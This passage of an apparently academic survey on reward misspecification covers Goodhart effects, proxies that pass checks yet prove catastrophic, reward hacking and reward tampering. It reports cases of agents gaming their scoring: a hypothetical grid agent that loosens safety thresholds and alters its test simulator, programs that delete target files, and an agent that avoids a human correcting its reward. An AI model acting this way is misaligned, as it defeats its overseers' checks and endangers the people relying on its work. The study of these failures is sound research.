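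In the first row of the table, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have 1/14. The proxy covers the more sensitive pair, and true utility rises at first, as the theorem predicts. The guarantee ends in the third row, where all four sensitivities are equal. A proxy that covered diversity and well-being instead would also omit two attributes, but true utility would fall immediately, from 16 to 14.1.

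Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer should keep replacing the proxy as the sensitivities change. Neth replies that the designer would then have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that she uses a proxy because she can't do this.

### Extremal Goodhart

When the proxy reaches 14.1, the true utility is also 14.1, well below the 24.5 predicted by a straight line through the first two rows of the table. An analyst who had seen only those two rows would have concluded that the proxy worked well. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call this type of failure extremal Goodhart. Optimising the proxy takes the world into a region where the previously observed relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

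They distinguish two causes. In model insufficiency, the analyst has fitted a simple relationship that is nearly right in the ordinary range, but the terms she left out matter further away, as with the recommender's straight line. In a change of regime, the relationship changes beyond some boundary. For instance, wind speed varies with height one way near the ground and another way above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect formula for low altitudes fails higher up.

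*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond the data. It contrasts this with regressional Goodhart, which occurs whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball coach chooses players by height alone. Regressional Goodhart is easier to anticipate because it doesn't involve a sharp change in behaviour.

Free variables matter here because they let the agent reach the extreme region. If diversity and well-being had to stay at 7, the recommender's proxy could never exceed 2, because no budget would be left to raise it further. If diversity alone could fall, the proxy could reach 10.1, and with both free, it can reach 14.1. Each variable that the system may sacrifice extends the proxy's range, and the failure occurs at the high end of that range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's impact-minimising robot would never reach that end because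 it holds omitted attributes constant.

Neth uses Theorem 1 to explain why correlations break down under optimisation. The theorem requires the proxy to rise with the attributes it includes, but true utility need not depend on those attributes. So the theorem also covers a proxy based on an attribute that nobody values but that has usually accompanied one people do value. The robot drives the valued attribute to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated beforehand.

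El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the discrepancy between the measure and the goal as a random quantity. They prove that whether over-optimisation is merely useless or actually harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. Two proxies that omit the same number of variables could have quite different tails, so the number of omitted variables may not determine whether over-optimisation is harmful.

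### Corners of a linear program

An older result in linear programming resembles Russell's sentence. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of n nonnegative variables, subject to m independent linear equations. The textbook chapter *Theory of Linear Programming* proves that if such a problem has an optimal solution, then at least one optimal solution is "basic", with at least n − m variables at zero, their lower bound. Geometrically, a basic solution is a corner of the feasible region.

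Suppose a robot must divide exactly 60 minutes among ten chores and earns a fixed number of points per minute for each. There are ten variables and one equation, so some optimal plan gives no time to at least nine of the chores. In that plan, the robot spends the whole hour on the chore that earns the most points per minute.

In this theorem, m is the number of equations that limit what is possible, so n − m is a different quantity from the n − k that counts free variables. The definition of a basic solution doesn't involve the reward. Even if the reward counted all ten chores at slightly different rates, the robot would still neglect nine of them. The extremes arise because everything is linear, so the sixtieth minute on the chore with the highest rate adds as much reward as the first. In the recommender example, each additional unit of revenue used more of the budget than the last, so the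 two mentioned attributes shared the budget evenly.

The theorem also does not determine which optimal solution an algorithm will find. If all ten chores earn the same reward, every division of the hour is optimal. The simplex method moves from corner to corner and would stop with 60 minutes on a single chore. A barrier method moves through the interior. *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*, a support answer from the optimisation software company Gurobi, explains that such a method ends at the analytic centre of the optimal solutions, which here is six minutes for each chore. When several solutions earn the same reward, the choice of algorithm can determine whether a variable goes to an extreme.

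### Free variables that drift

If a variable does not affect the reward, a capable agent may do nothing about it. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, use this case to explain why people reliably achieve the same goal with movements that differ every time. They show that the best controller corrects a deviation only when it interferes with the task. Correcting any other deviation brings no benefit, takes effort and may add noise, because motor noise grows with the strength of the command.

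They define redundancy using the optimal cost-to-go, which is the lowest expected cost of completing the task from a given state. A deviation is redundant if it leaves the cost-to-go unchanged. For small deviations, the same mathematical condition that leaves the cost-to-go unchanged also makes the controller's correction zero.

In one simulation, two masses on a line start 20 centimetres apart and must stop at the same place, but the task doesn't specify where. They always stop close together, but the meeting place varies a lot from trial to trial. Todorov and Jordan then change the task so that the midpoint between the masses must end at zero, and the variation shifts to the distance between them. In each task, the free quantity is a combination of the two positions, as with the water in the two sinks. A companion paper, *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002),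 also concludes that, for movement in general, the best strategy under uncertainty allows variability in dimensions irrelevant to the task.

Drift is much slower than a deliberate push. If a kitchen robot randomly nudges the radio's volume dial up or down a hundred times by equal amounts, the dial typically ends up about ten nudges from where it began. A robot with a reason to turn it up could move it the full hundred. Drift can still do harm, since a gas tap doesn't have to be fully open to be dangerous, and a robot with no incentive to disturb the tap has no incentive to close it either.

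Even a weak effect on cost may be enough to push an ignored variable in one direction rather than let it drift. Todorov and Jordan find that the optimal controller resists deviations towards higher-cost states and magnifies deviations towards lower-cost ones. If leaving the fridge ajar saves the robot half a second, a door that swings open by accident is likely to stay open.

### Modest targets and low variance

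This suggests that a designer could avoid extremes by asking for something ordinary. Armstrong considers that possibility in *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, where he begins by questioning Russell's sentence. He imagines an AI that can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. An AI designed to make as many widgets as possible has a reason to seek control over everything else, but one designed to make exactly 15 seems to have no such reason, because it can use the efficient method and stop.

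Armstrong argues that random events remove this reassurance. Let v be the number of widgets, let the AI's utility be −(v − 15)², and let π be its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Then

E[−(v − 15)² | π] = −Var(v | π) − (E[v | π] − 15)².

The last term is zero if the policy produces 15 widgets on average, which the efficient method does. But the AI also loses utility through the variance of v, and it can always gain by reducing that variance further. An ordinary target for v therefore implies a target of zero for its variance, which is very unusual in an uncertain world. To reduce the variance, the AI might build excess capacity, take over its supply chain or remove people who could get in the way. The argument doesn't depend on the square, since any smooth utility with a peak at 15 penalises spread around the peak.

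Uncertainty has created new couplings here, so the AI has reason to disturb more of the free variables, even though their number hasn't changed. Who owns the supplier doesn't affect the AI's utility directly, and might not matter at all in a perfectly predictable world. But once deliveries can fail, the supplier contributes to the variance of v, and the AI gains by controlling it.

The formula also limits how much the AI can gain. If ordinary production averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2, the expected utility is −4, and perfect control would raise it to 0. Taking over the supplier can therefore add at most 4 points. If the time and effort required subtracted 5 points, the AI would do better to accept occasional late deliveries.

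## How much must be specified as the number of states grows

A designer who accepts that her reward function will be imperfect needs to know how accurate it must be before an agent can safely optimise it, and whether the required accuracy rises with the number of states. The second question could matter a great deal, because each extra yes/no variable doubles the number of states.

### One wrong state

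Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an agent, compare its values with human values, and release it if the two are close enough. In their finite model, f(x) is the value people give state x and g(x) is the value the agent gives it, both between 0 and 1. The agent passes the check if f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. It then optimises for g with increasing power, until nearly all the probability lies on the states where g is highest. The proxy g is catastrophic if this drives expected human value down to the value of the worst state, wherever the optimisation starts and whatever method it uses.

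Suppose people prefer some states to others but rate none as perfect, so f is always below 1. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the check exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. In that case, the check allows one wrong state, so g can match f everywhere except at the worst state, where g equals 1. If β is smaller, the check allows no wrong states, so only f can pass.

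In their railway example, two trains approach a junction and the agent controls two switches.

| Setting | Human value | Value under a catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, so it passes whenever β is 1/4 or more. With 20 switches there would be 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings, and if only one were wrong, the threshold would fall to about one in a million. An inspector who tried settings at random would need about 3.1 million trials for a 95% chance of finding the wrong one.

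The threshold is higher if people rate some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then lower the ratings of all those states as well as raise the rating of a bad one. If P states are perfect and f takes at least three different values, the threshold is (P + 1)/|X|. In the ten-variable kitchen, 8 of the 1,024 states satisfy the household completely. If the household also distinguishes between degrees of failure, the threshold is 9/1,024, or about 0.9%. If the kitchen has thirty more variables and the household cares about none of them, the threshold falls only slightly, to 0.8%. If each of the thirty has one acceptable value, the threshold falls to about one in 122 billion.

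This result supports the idea that bigger environments are harder to specify, but the difficulty depends on how many variables people care about, not how many the reward leaves free. For example, the catastrophic railway proxy depends on both switches and leaves no variables free. The kitchen robot's three-job reward leaves seven variables free but isn't catastrophic in this sense, because some optimisers would stop in one of its acceptable top-scoring states.

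### Spikes in a continuous world

Cross and colleagues describe a world by n numbers between 0 and 1. The functions f and g vary continuously, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. They draw test states from a probability density, and the agent passes if the chance that f and g differ by more than α is below β. For any f and n, some catastrophic proxy passes, however small α and β are.

The proof builds one:

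1. Start with f and trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by less than α.
2. Find a state b where f is 0, and add a narrow spike there that rises to 1.
3. Add a narrow spike down to 0 at some other state, so that the proxy still covers the full range.
4. Narrow both spikes until the chance of a test state landing in either is below β.

The proxy's only maximum is now at b, which is the worst state by human standards, or tied for worst, so an optimiser with enough power ends up there.

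Under the theorem, the number of dimensions doesn't affect whether such a proxy exists, but it does affect how narrow the spike must be to escape random tests. A spike of radius 0.25, centred away from the edges, covers half of a one-dimensional world, so random tests would hit it almost immediately. In ten dimensions, a spike of the same radius covers about two millionths of the space, so random tests would rarely hit it.

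Cross and colleagues point out that if f has a single worst state and the researchers test exactly that state, no fully catastrophic proxy can pass. But proxies that bring human value arbitrarily close to the minimum can still pass.

### Bits about the true reward

We can also measure the designer's task by how much she has to tell the agent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that depend only on outcomes, where an outcome can be an entire history of events. The designer chooses a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how it works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

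Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One is the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the best expected true reward from competently optimising a reward unrelated to the true one. They expect this to be much worse, since a very capable robot would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The safety threshold lies between the two, and they call any performance below it catastrophic.

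The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can bring it about. Averaging over the environments the agent might face gives the expected attainability. Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome, v the safety threshold, and b the average true reward from optimising an unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. If the agent performs at or above v, and some further assumptions hold, then

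information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/p) × D(v‖b),

where D(v‖b) = v log2(v/b) + (1 − v) log2((1 − v)/(1 − b)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The designer's message must contain at least that many bits.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, let v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p = 1/1,000,000. Then D is 0.5 log2(50) + 0.5 log2(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits, and the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. But if the designer conveys her preferences by choosing one outcome from each of a series of randomly drawn pairs, each choice supplies at most one bit, so she would have to make at least 2.3 million choices.

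D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. Making b ten thousand times smaller raises D only from 2.33 to about 9 bits, but making p ten thousand times smaller multiplies the whole bound by ten thousand.

Marklund and colleagues explain the factor 1/p with a simplified case. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which one when she writes the reward, so she is in effect writing a contingency plan. The agent will choose whichever outcome in the attainable group has the highest proxy reward, so the reward must rank a good outcome first in a large share of the groups. If specifying one group gives the agent no information about the others, she must specify about a million times D.

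The number of outcomes doesn't appear in the bound. If the robot can reliably bring about any state of the kitchen, p is 1 no matter how many variables there are, and the designer only has to name one acceptable state. With 8 acceptable states out of 1,024, that takes log2(128) = 7 bits, one for each variable the household cares about. Adding thirty more variables with one acceptable value each would raise the total to 37 bits and multiply the number of states by about a billion.

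Attainability falls when outcomes include things the agent can't control. Suppose a full description of the evening includes twenty independent yes/no facts, such as whether it rains or a neighbour calls, each equally likely to go either way. Then no complete outcome has an attainability above 1/2^20, or about one in a million. A larger environment therefore raises the bound if it adds facts outside the agent's control, whereas in the earlier count of exploitable variables, the designer could ignore anything out of the robot's reach.

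### When one outcome resembles another

That conclusion depends heavily on the theorem's assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, learning that a tidy kitchen is good on a dry evening gives no information about whether it is good on a wet one. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the assumption as a limitation.

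A second theorem covers a world where outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance of reaching a group rather than a single outcome. If the household doesn't care about the rain, the neighbour or the other eighteen facts, then outcomes that differ only in those facts belong in one group. The robot can reach any such group at will, so p rises from one in a million to 1, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 2.33 bits.

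Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising across outcomes is unlikely to remove the problem. They consider an environment without chance events, in which similar outcomes are equally attainable. Reaching a group of outcomes is then no easier than reaching one of its members, so the bound stays as large as before. They call their version of this condition extreme and leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. The condition fails in the rain example, because exactly one of the million outcomes in a group is attainable on any given evening. A large bound therefore needs uncontrollable facts that change what people want, such as a storm that makes an open window a mistake. Even then, one rule about storms may cover many evenings.

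Their estimate for a real system is much larger than the kitchen figures. For a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. This probably overstates the need, because the bound depends on the bits required to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits required to describe it completely.

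The theorem also assumes that what is attainable is independent of what is good. In a lived-in house the two are related, since the vase is intact partly because somebody has taken care of it. Marklund and colleagues mention that learning from the environment could reduce the designer's burden, as could questions and feedback while the agent works. Their bound applies only when the designer fixes the reward in advance.

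### A crude proxy under light pressure

A reward that contains too little information to be safe under full optimisation can still be useful to a weaker agent. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and shifts towards those with higher proxy reward, but is penalised for moving away from the starting mixture. Each policy's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(λ × expected proxy reward), where λ sets the optimisation pressure.

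For any number of bits above zero, however small, there is a proxy containing at most that many bits, and a pressure λ above zero, with which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that some policies in the starting mixture sometimes turn out better than others. Its proof uses a proxy made of the scaled-down true reward plus random noise. As λ increases from 0, expected true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to the variance in true value among the starting policies. The theorem gives no minimum size for the improvement and no method for finding the right λ.

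Cross and colleagues use the same exponential formula, applied to states, as one example of an optimiser, so the railway can illustrate the rise and fall. The 20 switches have 1,048,576 settings. Suppose one setting causes a crash and is worth 0, about half of the others are worth 0.9, and the rest are worth 0.4. The proxy rates the crash at 1.0 and every other setting correctly. All settings start out equally likely, and k is the optimisation pressure.

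| Pressure k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a million | 0.65 |
| 20 | about 14 in a million | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4% | 0.86 |
| 140 | 70% | 0.27 |
| 200 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Almost all the benefit arrives by k = 20, long before a crash becomes likely. The chance of a crash reaches 50% at a pressure of about 132, compared with about 4.3 in the two-switch example. Each additional switch raises that threshold by about 7, so a bigger world makes the bad state harder for both the optimiser and the inspector to find, though the optimiser soon reaches it if pressure keeps rising.

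Cross and colleagues suggest designs that don't maximise, such as a quantiliser, which picks at random from a top-ranked fraction of the options. A quantiliser choosing from the top 1% of the 20-switch settings would crash about once in 10,500 attempts.

### Pairs of rewards that never conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

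They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. In a house with any larger number of equally valuable rooms, a proxy could still safely omit one room but not two.

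This applies only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the owner's reward and the proxy that omits the kitchen become a hackable pair. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.9 from the second.

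Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial (it gives every policy the same return) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies identically). Expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Because randomness lets a policy adjust these frequencies slightly in every direction, two rewards that weight them differently will disagree about some small adjustment, unless the differences in weights never affect the ranking.

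The theorem covers every environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, provided the agent can reach every state. It already applies with two states, so the number of states doesn't matter. It still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues' original theorem was that if at least two policies visit states and actions with different frequencies, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out an exception. With only two policies, a non-trivial proxy must rank them either the same way as a non-trivial true reward or the opposite way, so it is either equivalent or hackable. The same is true whenever the policies' visit frequencies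 all lie on a single line, and the corrected theorem excludes that case. The paper calls the oversight minor and also gives a different proof of the result for stochastic policies.

Hackability doesn't depend on the size or direction of a disagreement between the proxy and the true reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, even though an agent is unlikely to find them by optimising the proxy. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that future work should weight each disagreement by how likely it is to arise during training.

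*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies a graded standard to a related problem, in which the reward is right but the agent's model of its environment is wrong. This standard ignores disagreements no larger than a tolerance ε. Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 at each step, the model's transition probabilities are off by at most one percentage point, and ε is 1. No disagreement can exceed the tolerance if the agent's effective planning horizon is at most 11 steps. This limit on the horizon depends on the tolerance and the model's error, not on the number of states.

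### How likely a bad proxy is

A catastrophic proxy can pass a check, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show training would produce one. They describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong check to be well aligned. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

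The railway example shows how much depends on that distribution. Suppose trains crash whenever two particular switches are both on "turn", so a quarter of all settings cause a crash. Suppose also that the proxy rates every safe setting correctly and below 1, but each crash setting independently has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving the top score of 1. With two switches there is one crash setting, and the chance of a catastrophic proxy is one in a million. With 20 switches there are 262,144 crash settings, and the chance is about 23%. With 30 switches it is practically certain. If errors are independent, the chance of catastrophe rises quickly as the environment grows.

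The errors in a learned reward need not be independent. A proxy that has learned that those two switches must never both be on "turn" is right about every crash setting, and one that has learned the opposite is wrong about all of them, however many switches are added. Whether the number of switches matters therefore depends on how the proxy generalises, which is also what Marklund and colleagues' bound was most sensitive to.

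Cross and colleagues propose a next step based on evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions. A proxy that is right everywhere except at one isolated state would probably take longer to describe than one without the exception, so training might be less likely to produce it. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and they note that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function almost arbitrarily large or small. A useful estimate would require knowing which functions are simple for the particular training process.

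## Why constraining every variable may not constrain the outcome

A designer can add variables to the reward until it depends on every variable in the description, and the reward may still give a high score to a result the designer would reject. A variable counts as constrained as soon as changing it can change the reward, which is a weak requirement. An outcome is constrained only if the designer would accept every result that scores well.

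A reward function can constrain every variable without constraining the outcome in at least four ways. It may trade one variable against another at the wrong rate. It may depend on a sensor or a record instead of the variable itself. It may score variables only separately, not in combination, or score only the end state, regardless of how the agent got there.

### Wrong rates of exchange

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that omit something people value, whereas Cross and colleagues study proxies that include everything people value. Both assume that human value, U, rises with each of its attributes. In Cross and colleagues' work, the proxy, V, is a different function of the same attributes and also rises with each of them. They call it a tradeoff proxy because U and V can disagree only about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

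A feasible combination of attributes lies on the Pareto frontier if no other feasible combination has more of one attribute and at least as much of all the rest. Let η be any level of human value below the best feasible one. By Theorem 6.1, if the feasible region is bounded, there is a tradeoff proxy whose unlimited optimisation is certain to bring human value down to η or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less.

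The first half of the proof shows that the proxy's highest point must be on the frontier, because anywhere else the agent could gain some of one attribute without losing any of another. So if people value every frontier point above η, an agent that maximizes the proxy leaves them above η. For the second half, Cross and colleagues take any frontier point and construct a proxy whose contour bends around the feasible region and touches it only at that point, which therefore has the highest score.

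Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers but leave money for fewer meals. To use invented numbers, let m be the number of meals in hundreds and q be satisfaction from 0 to 10, and suppose the budget requires m² + q² ≤ 100. If the owner values m + q, the best plan sets each to about 7.07, for a total of 14.1.

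Now suppose the proxy is m + q³/1000. It rises with satisfaction, but it is highest at m = 10 and q = 0, where the restaurant serves 1,000 meals that nobody enjoys and the owner's total is 10. A proxy that ignored satisfaction would lead to the same plan, so adding satisfaction lowers the number of free attributes from one to zero without changing the result.

How much value people lose when the agent uses a wrong rate depends on the shape of the feasible region. Cross and colleagues also mention a case in which people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b. The regions below are invented.

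| Feasible combinations | Agent's choice | Share of the best human value |
|---|---|---|
| a and b can each reach 10 independently | a = 10, b = 10 | 100% |
| a² + b² ≤ 100 | a = 4.5, b = 8.9 | 80% |
| a + b ≤ 10 | a = 0, b = 10 | 50% |

Cross and colleagues note that their theorem needs a bounded region and, like their other results, shows only that bad proxies exist. A tradeoff proxy still guarantees that the agent moves toward the frontier, so the restaurant owner can't end up with less than 10. A proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if the region contains a point that is neither better nor worse than any other on every attribute at once. The restaurant has no such point, since 1,000 unpleasant meals are better than 500. Cross and colleagues consider regions with such a point unnatural, as they do regions where every tradeoff proxy is safe, like the one in the first row.

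### Readings in place of things

The restaurant agent had accurate data, but Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that can interfere with its data. This agent maintains an energy grid's software, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and the outage count falls. It also changes the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

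The example is hypothetical, though Marklund and colleagues compare it to reports of agents that modified the tests used to score them. They add that a designer who notices a particular failure can usually patch the reward to rule it out. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

After the agent loosens the thresholds, the outage count is still correct, because there are fewer outages, but it is no longer a good sign that the grid is safe. Changing the simulator causes a different kind of problem: the test results no longer reflect the grid.

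Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study failures like the simulator change. They define reward tampering as the agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The agent can change the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains that program, which they call reward function tampering. It can also change the information the program receives, which they call RF-input tampering. A self-driving car, for example, might discover a GPS bug that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. They distinguish both kinds of tampering from cases where the program and its inputs work as built but the program gives high scores to the wrong states.

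Two versions of a grid world illustrate the difference. In both, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and the intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In the first version, two squares hold the weights for rocks and diamonds, and each weight switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its square. An agent that maximises reward sets both weights to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. In the second version, the agent and the reward program see only four nearby squares. The agent can step on a certain square to add a fake diamond to that view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most by filling all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

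*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes an experiment that scored evolving programs by how closely their output matched a target stored in text files. One program deleted the target files, and every program then received a perfect score.

These cases also make the count of free variables ambiguous. If an experimenter lists the diamond's position and assumes that the camera image follows from it, the position is constrained, because moving the diamond changes the reward. But if she lists the image as a separate variable and holds it fixed, moving the diamond no longer affects the reward, so its position is free. The second description is safer for predicting what a capable agent will do, since such an agent may find a way to change the position or the image without changing the other.

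Everitt and colleagues also examine ways to remove the incentive to tamper. One is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function later brings no direct benefit. But such an agent may still avoid correction. In the version with adjustable weights, the reward function wrongly favours rocks at first, and a human user corrects it if the agent passes by. An agent that considers how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, while one that ignores this effect accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

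The designer can address tampered inputs by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped a picture over its lens need not believe there is a diamond behind it. This works only if the reward program can interpret the beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a designer using their methods must still specify a good reward. On the energy grid, such methods might protect the simulator, but they would not stop the agent from loosening the thresholds.

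### Checks that pass one at a time

Even when the reward depends on the right things and nobody tampers with the readings, separate checks can miss a bad combination. In Cross and colleagues' railway junction, a train is only delayed if it turns alone, but the trains crash if both turn. Suppose each switch can also jam halfway, and the designer checks that each one is either straight or turned. Both switches are then constrained variables, because jamming either one fails a check. Four of the nine possible settings pass, including the one where both trains turn and crash.

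Other separate checks could exclude the crash only by also excluding a setting that is merely slow. If "turned" is acceptable for train 1 and also for train 2, the checks will pass a setting in which both trains turn, so the designer would have to forbid one of the trains from ever turning. She needs a rule that the two trains must not both turn, which no check on a single switch can express.

Ten such junctions have 20 switches, and about a million settings pass the separate checks. Each junction has three settings that avoid a crash, so only 3^10 = 59,049 of the passing settings are safe. The reward constrains all 20 variables, yet about 94% of the passing settings include at least one crash. One more rule for each junction would exclude every setting with a crash.

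### A correct ending by a bad route

In Marklund and colleagues' model, an outcome can be a whole history, so a reward that depends only on outcomes could still penalise something that happened along the way. Many rewards in use, however, depend mostly on the end state.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark for customer-service agents. A customer with seven flight reservations suspected that some were mistakes. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the airline's agent, cancelled the right two. It received a perfect score because the final database and its final message matched the expected ones. The paper's checking tool found several faults in how the model did the task. The model combined messages to the customer with database commands, which its instructions prohibited, and it never checked that the cancellations had gone through.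 These faults are minor, and the tool had generated the plan that called for the final check. But skipping such a check could matter if a cancellation silently failed.

Some breaches don't change the end state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark of business tasks whose test runner can report differences between databases field by field. The benchmark needs additional checks for requirements whose breach wouldn't show up in the database, such as not revealing a hotel's confidential classification. An agent that tells a customer the classification changes no field, so the reward could constrain every variable in the database and still miss the disclosure.

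Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimate how common such problems are. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks, then checked the runs the benchmark had marked as successes for policy breaches, false statements, unanswered questions and similar faults. Between 27% and 78% of those successes contained at least one fault. The share of tasks a model completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24% when runs with faults no longer counted as successes.

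These rates are uncertain because GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 cases by hand and also found flaws in the benchmark, including tasks that didn't allow for legitimate ways of completing them. The faults also aren't necessarily exploitation, since an agent that misquotes a refund policy may gain nothing by it. The results are better evidence that the score leaves a lot unconstrained than that the models exploited this.

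A designer can add the route to the state, as with the running total of splashes in the kitchen.

### Two checks that fix a whole list

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment with GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants and favouring those that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests without any sorting because it contained nothing that could be out of order.

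The obvious patch is to require the output to have the right length. Suppose the input has twenty digits and includes each digit from 0 to 9 at least once. Every position in the output is now a constrained variable, because some change to it would break the order. But 10,015,005 lists of twenty digits are in order, and only one of them is the correct answer. The designer might then add twenty more checks, each requiring the digit at one position to occur somewhere in the input. Since every digit occurs in the input, these checks exclude nothing further, and a program that returned twenty zeros would still pass.

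*Loop invariants* (2012) specifies sorting with two conditions. The output must be in order, and it must be a permutation of the input, with the same elements each occurring the same number of times. A program could satisfy the permutation condition alone by returning its input unchanged, but the two conditions together allow only one output list for a given input.

*Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction. Any two lists that satisfy both conditions must start with the smallest element of the input, so their first elements are equal. After that element is removed from both, the remaining lists are still in order and are permutations of the same shorter list, so their next elements must also be equal. Repeating this step shows that the two lists are identical, however long they are.

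| Checks on the twenty-digit output | Free positions | Wrong lists that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Right length | 20 | about 10^20 |
| Right length, in order | 0 | 10,015,004 |
| Right length, in order, each digit occurs in the input | 0 | 10,015,004 |
| In order, permutation of the input | 0 | 0 |

Separate checks could also determine the answer if each compared one position with its correct value. But the designer would have to sort each new list herself to find those values. A list of a million numbers would need a million such checks, whereas the same two conditions apply to a list of any length.

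A program that meets the two conditions while sorting customer records by surname can still put two people called Smith in either order, so the designer needs another rule if their order matters. The conditions also apply only to the output, so a program could satisfy both and delete a file along the way. Few tasks have such a short and complete specification, and nobody has found two conditions that pick out every tidy house, for example.

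### What happens to the count

In the sorting example, the number of wrong lists that pass falls from ten million to zero while the number of free positions stays at zero. On the energy grid, the number of constrained variables could rise without reducing the number of bad outcomes that score well. Suppose the utility adds 200 simulated readings to the reward, such as line temperatures and voltages, that were already in the state. This constrains 200 more variables, but if the agent controls the simulator, it can make all the readings look good, and every dangerous threshold setting that scored well before can still score well.

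The count does better in the ten-variable kitchen, where requiring the burner to be off lowers the number of bad top-scoring states from 120 to 56. This works because the burner has one correct setting, the reward depends on the burner itself, and the robot can turn it off without giving up any other requirement. The household's preference about the burner doesn't depend on the other variables, and only the state at the end of the evening matters. If any of these conditions fails, constraining another variable may exclude few or none of the bad outcomes that score well.

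## Side-effect experiments in simulated worlds

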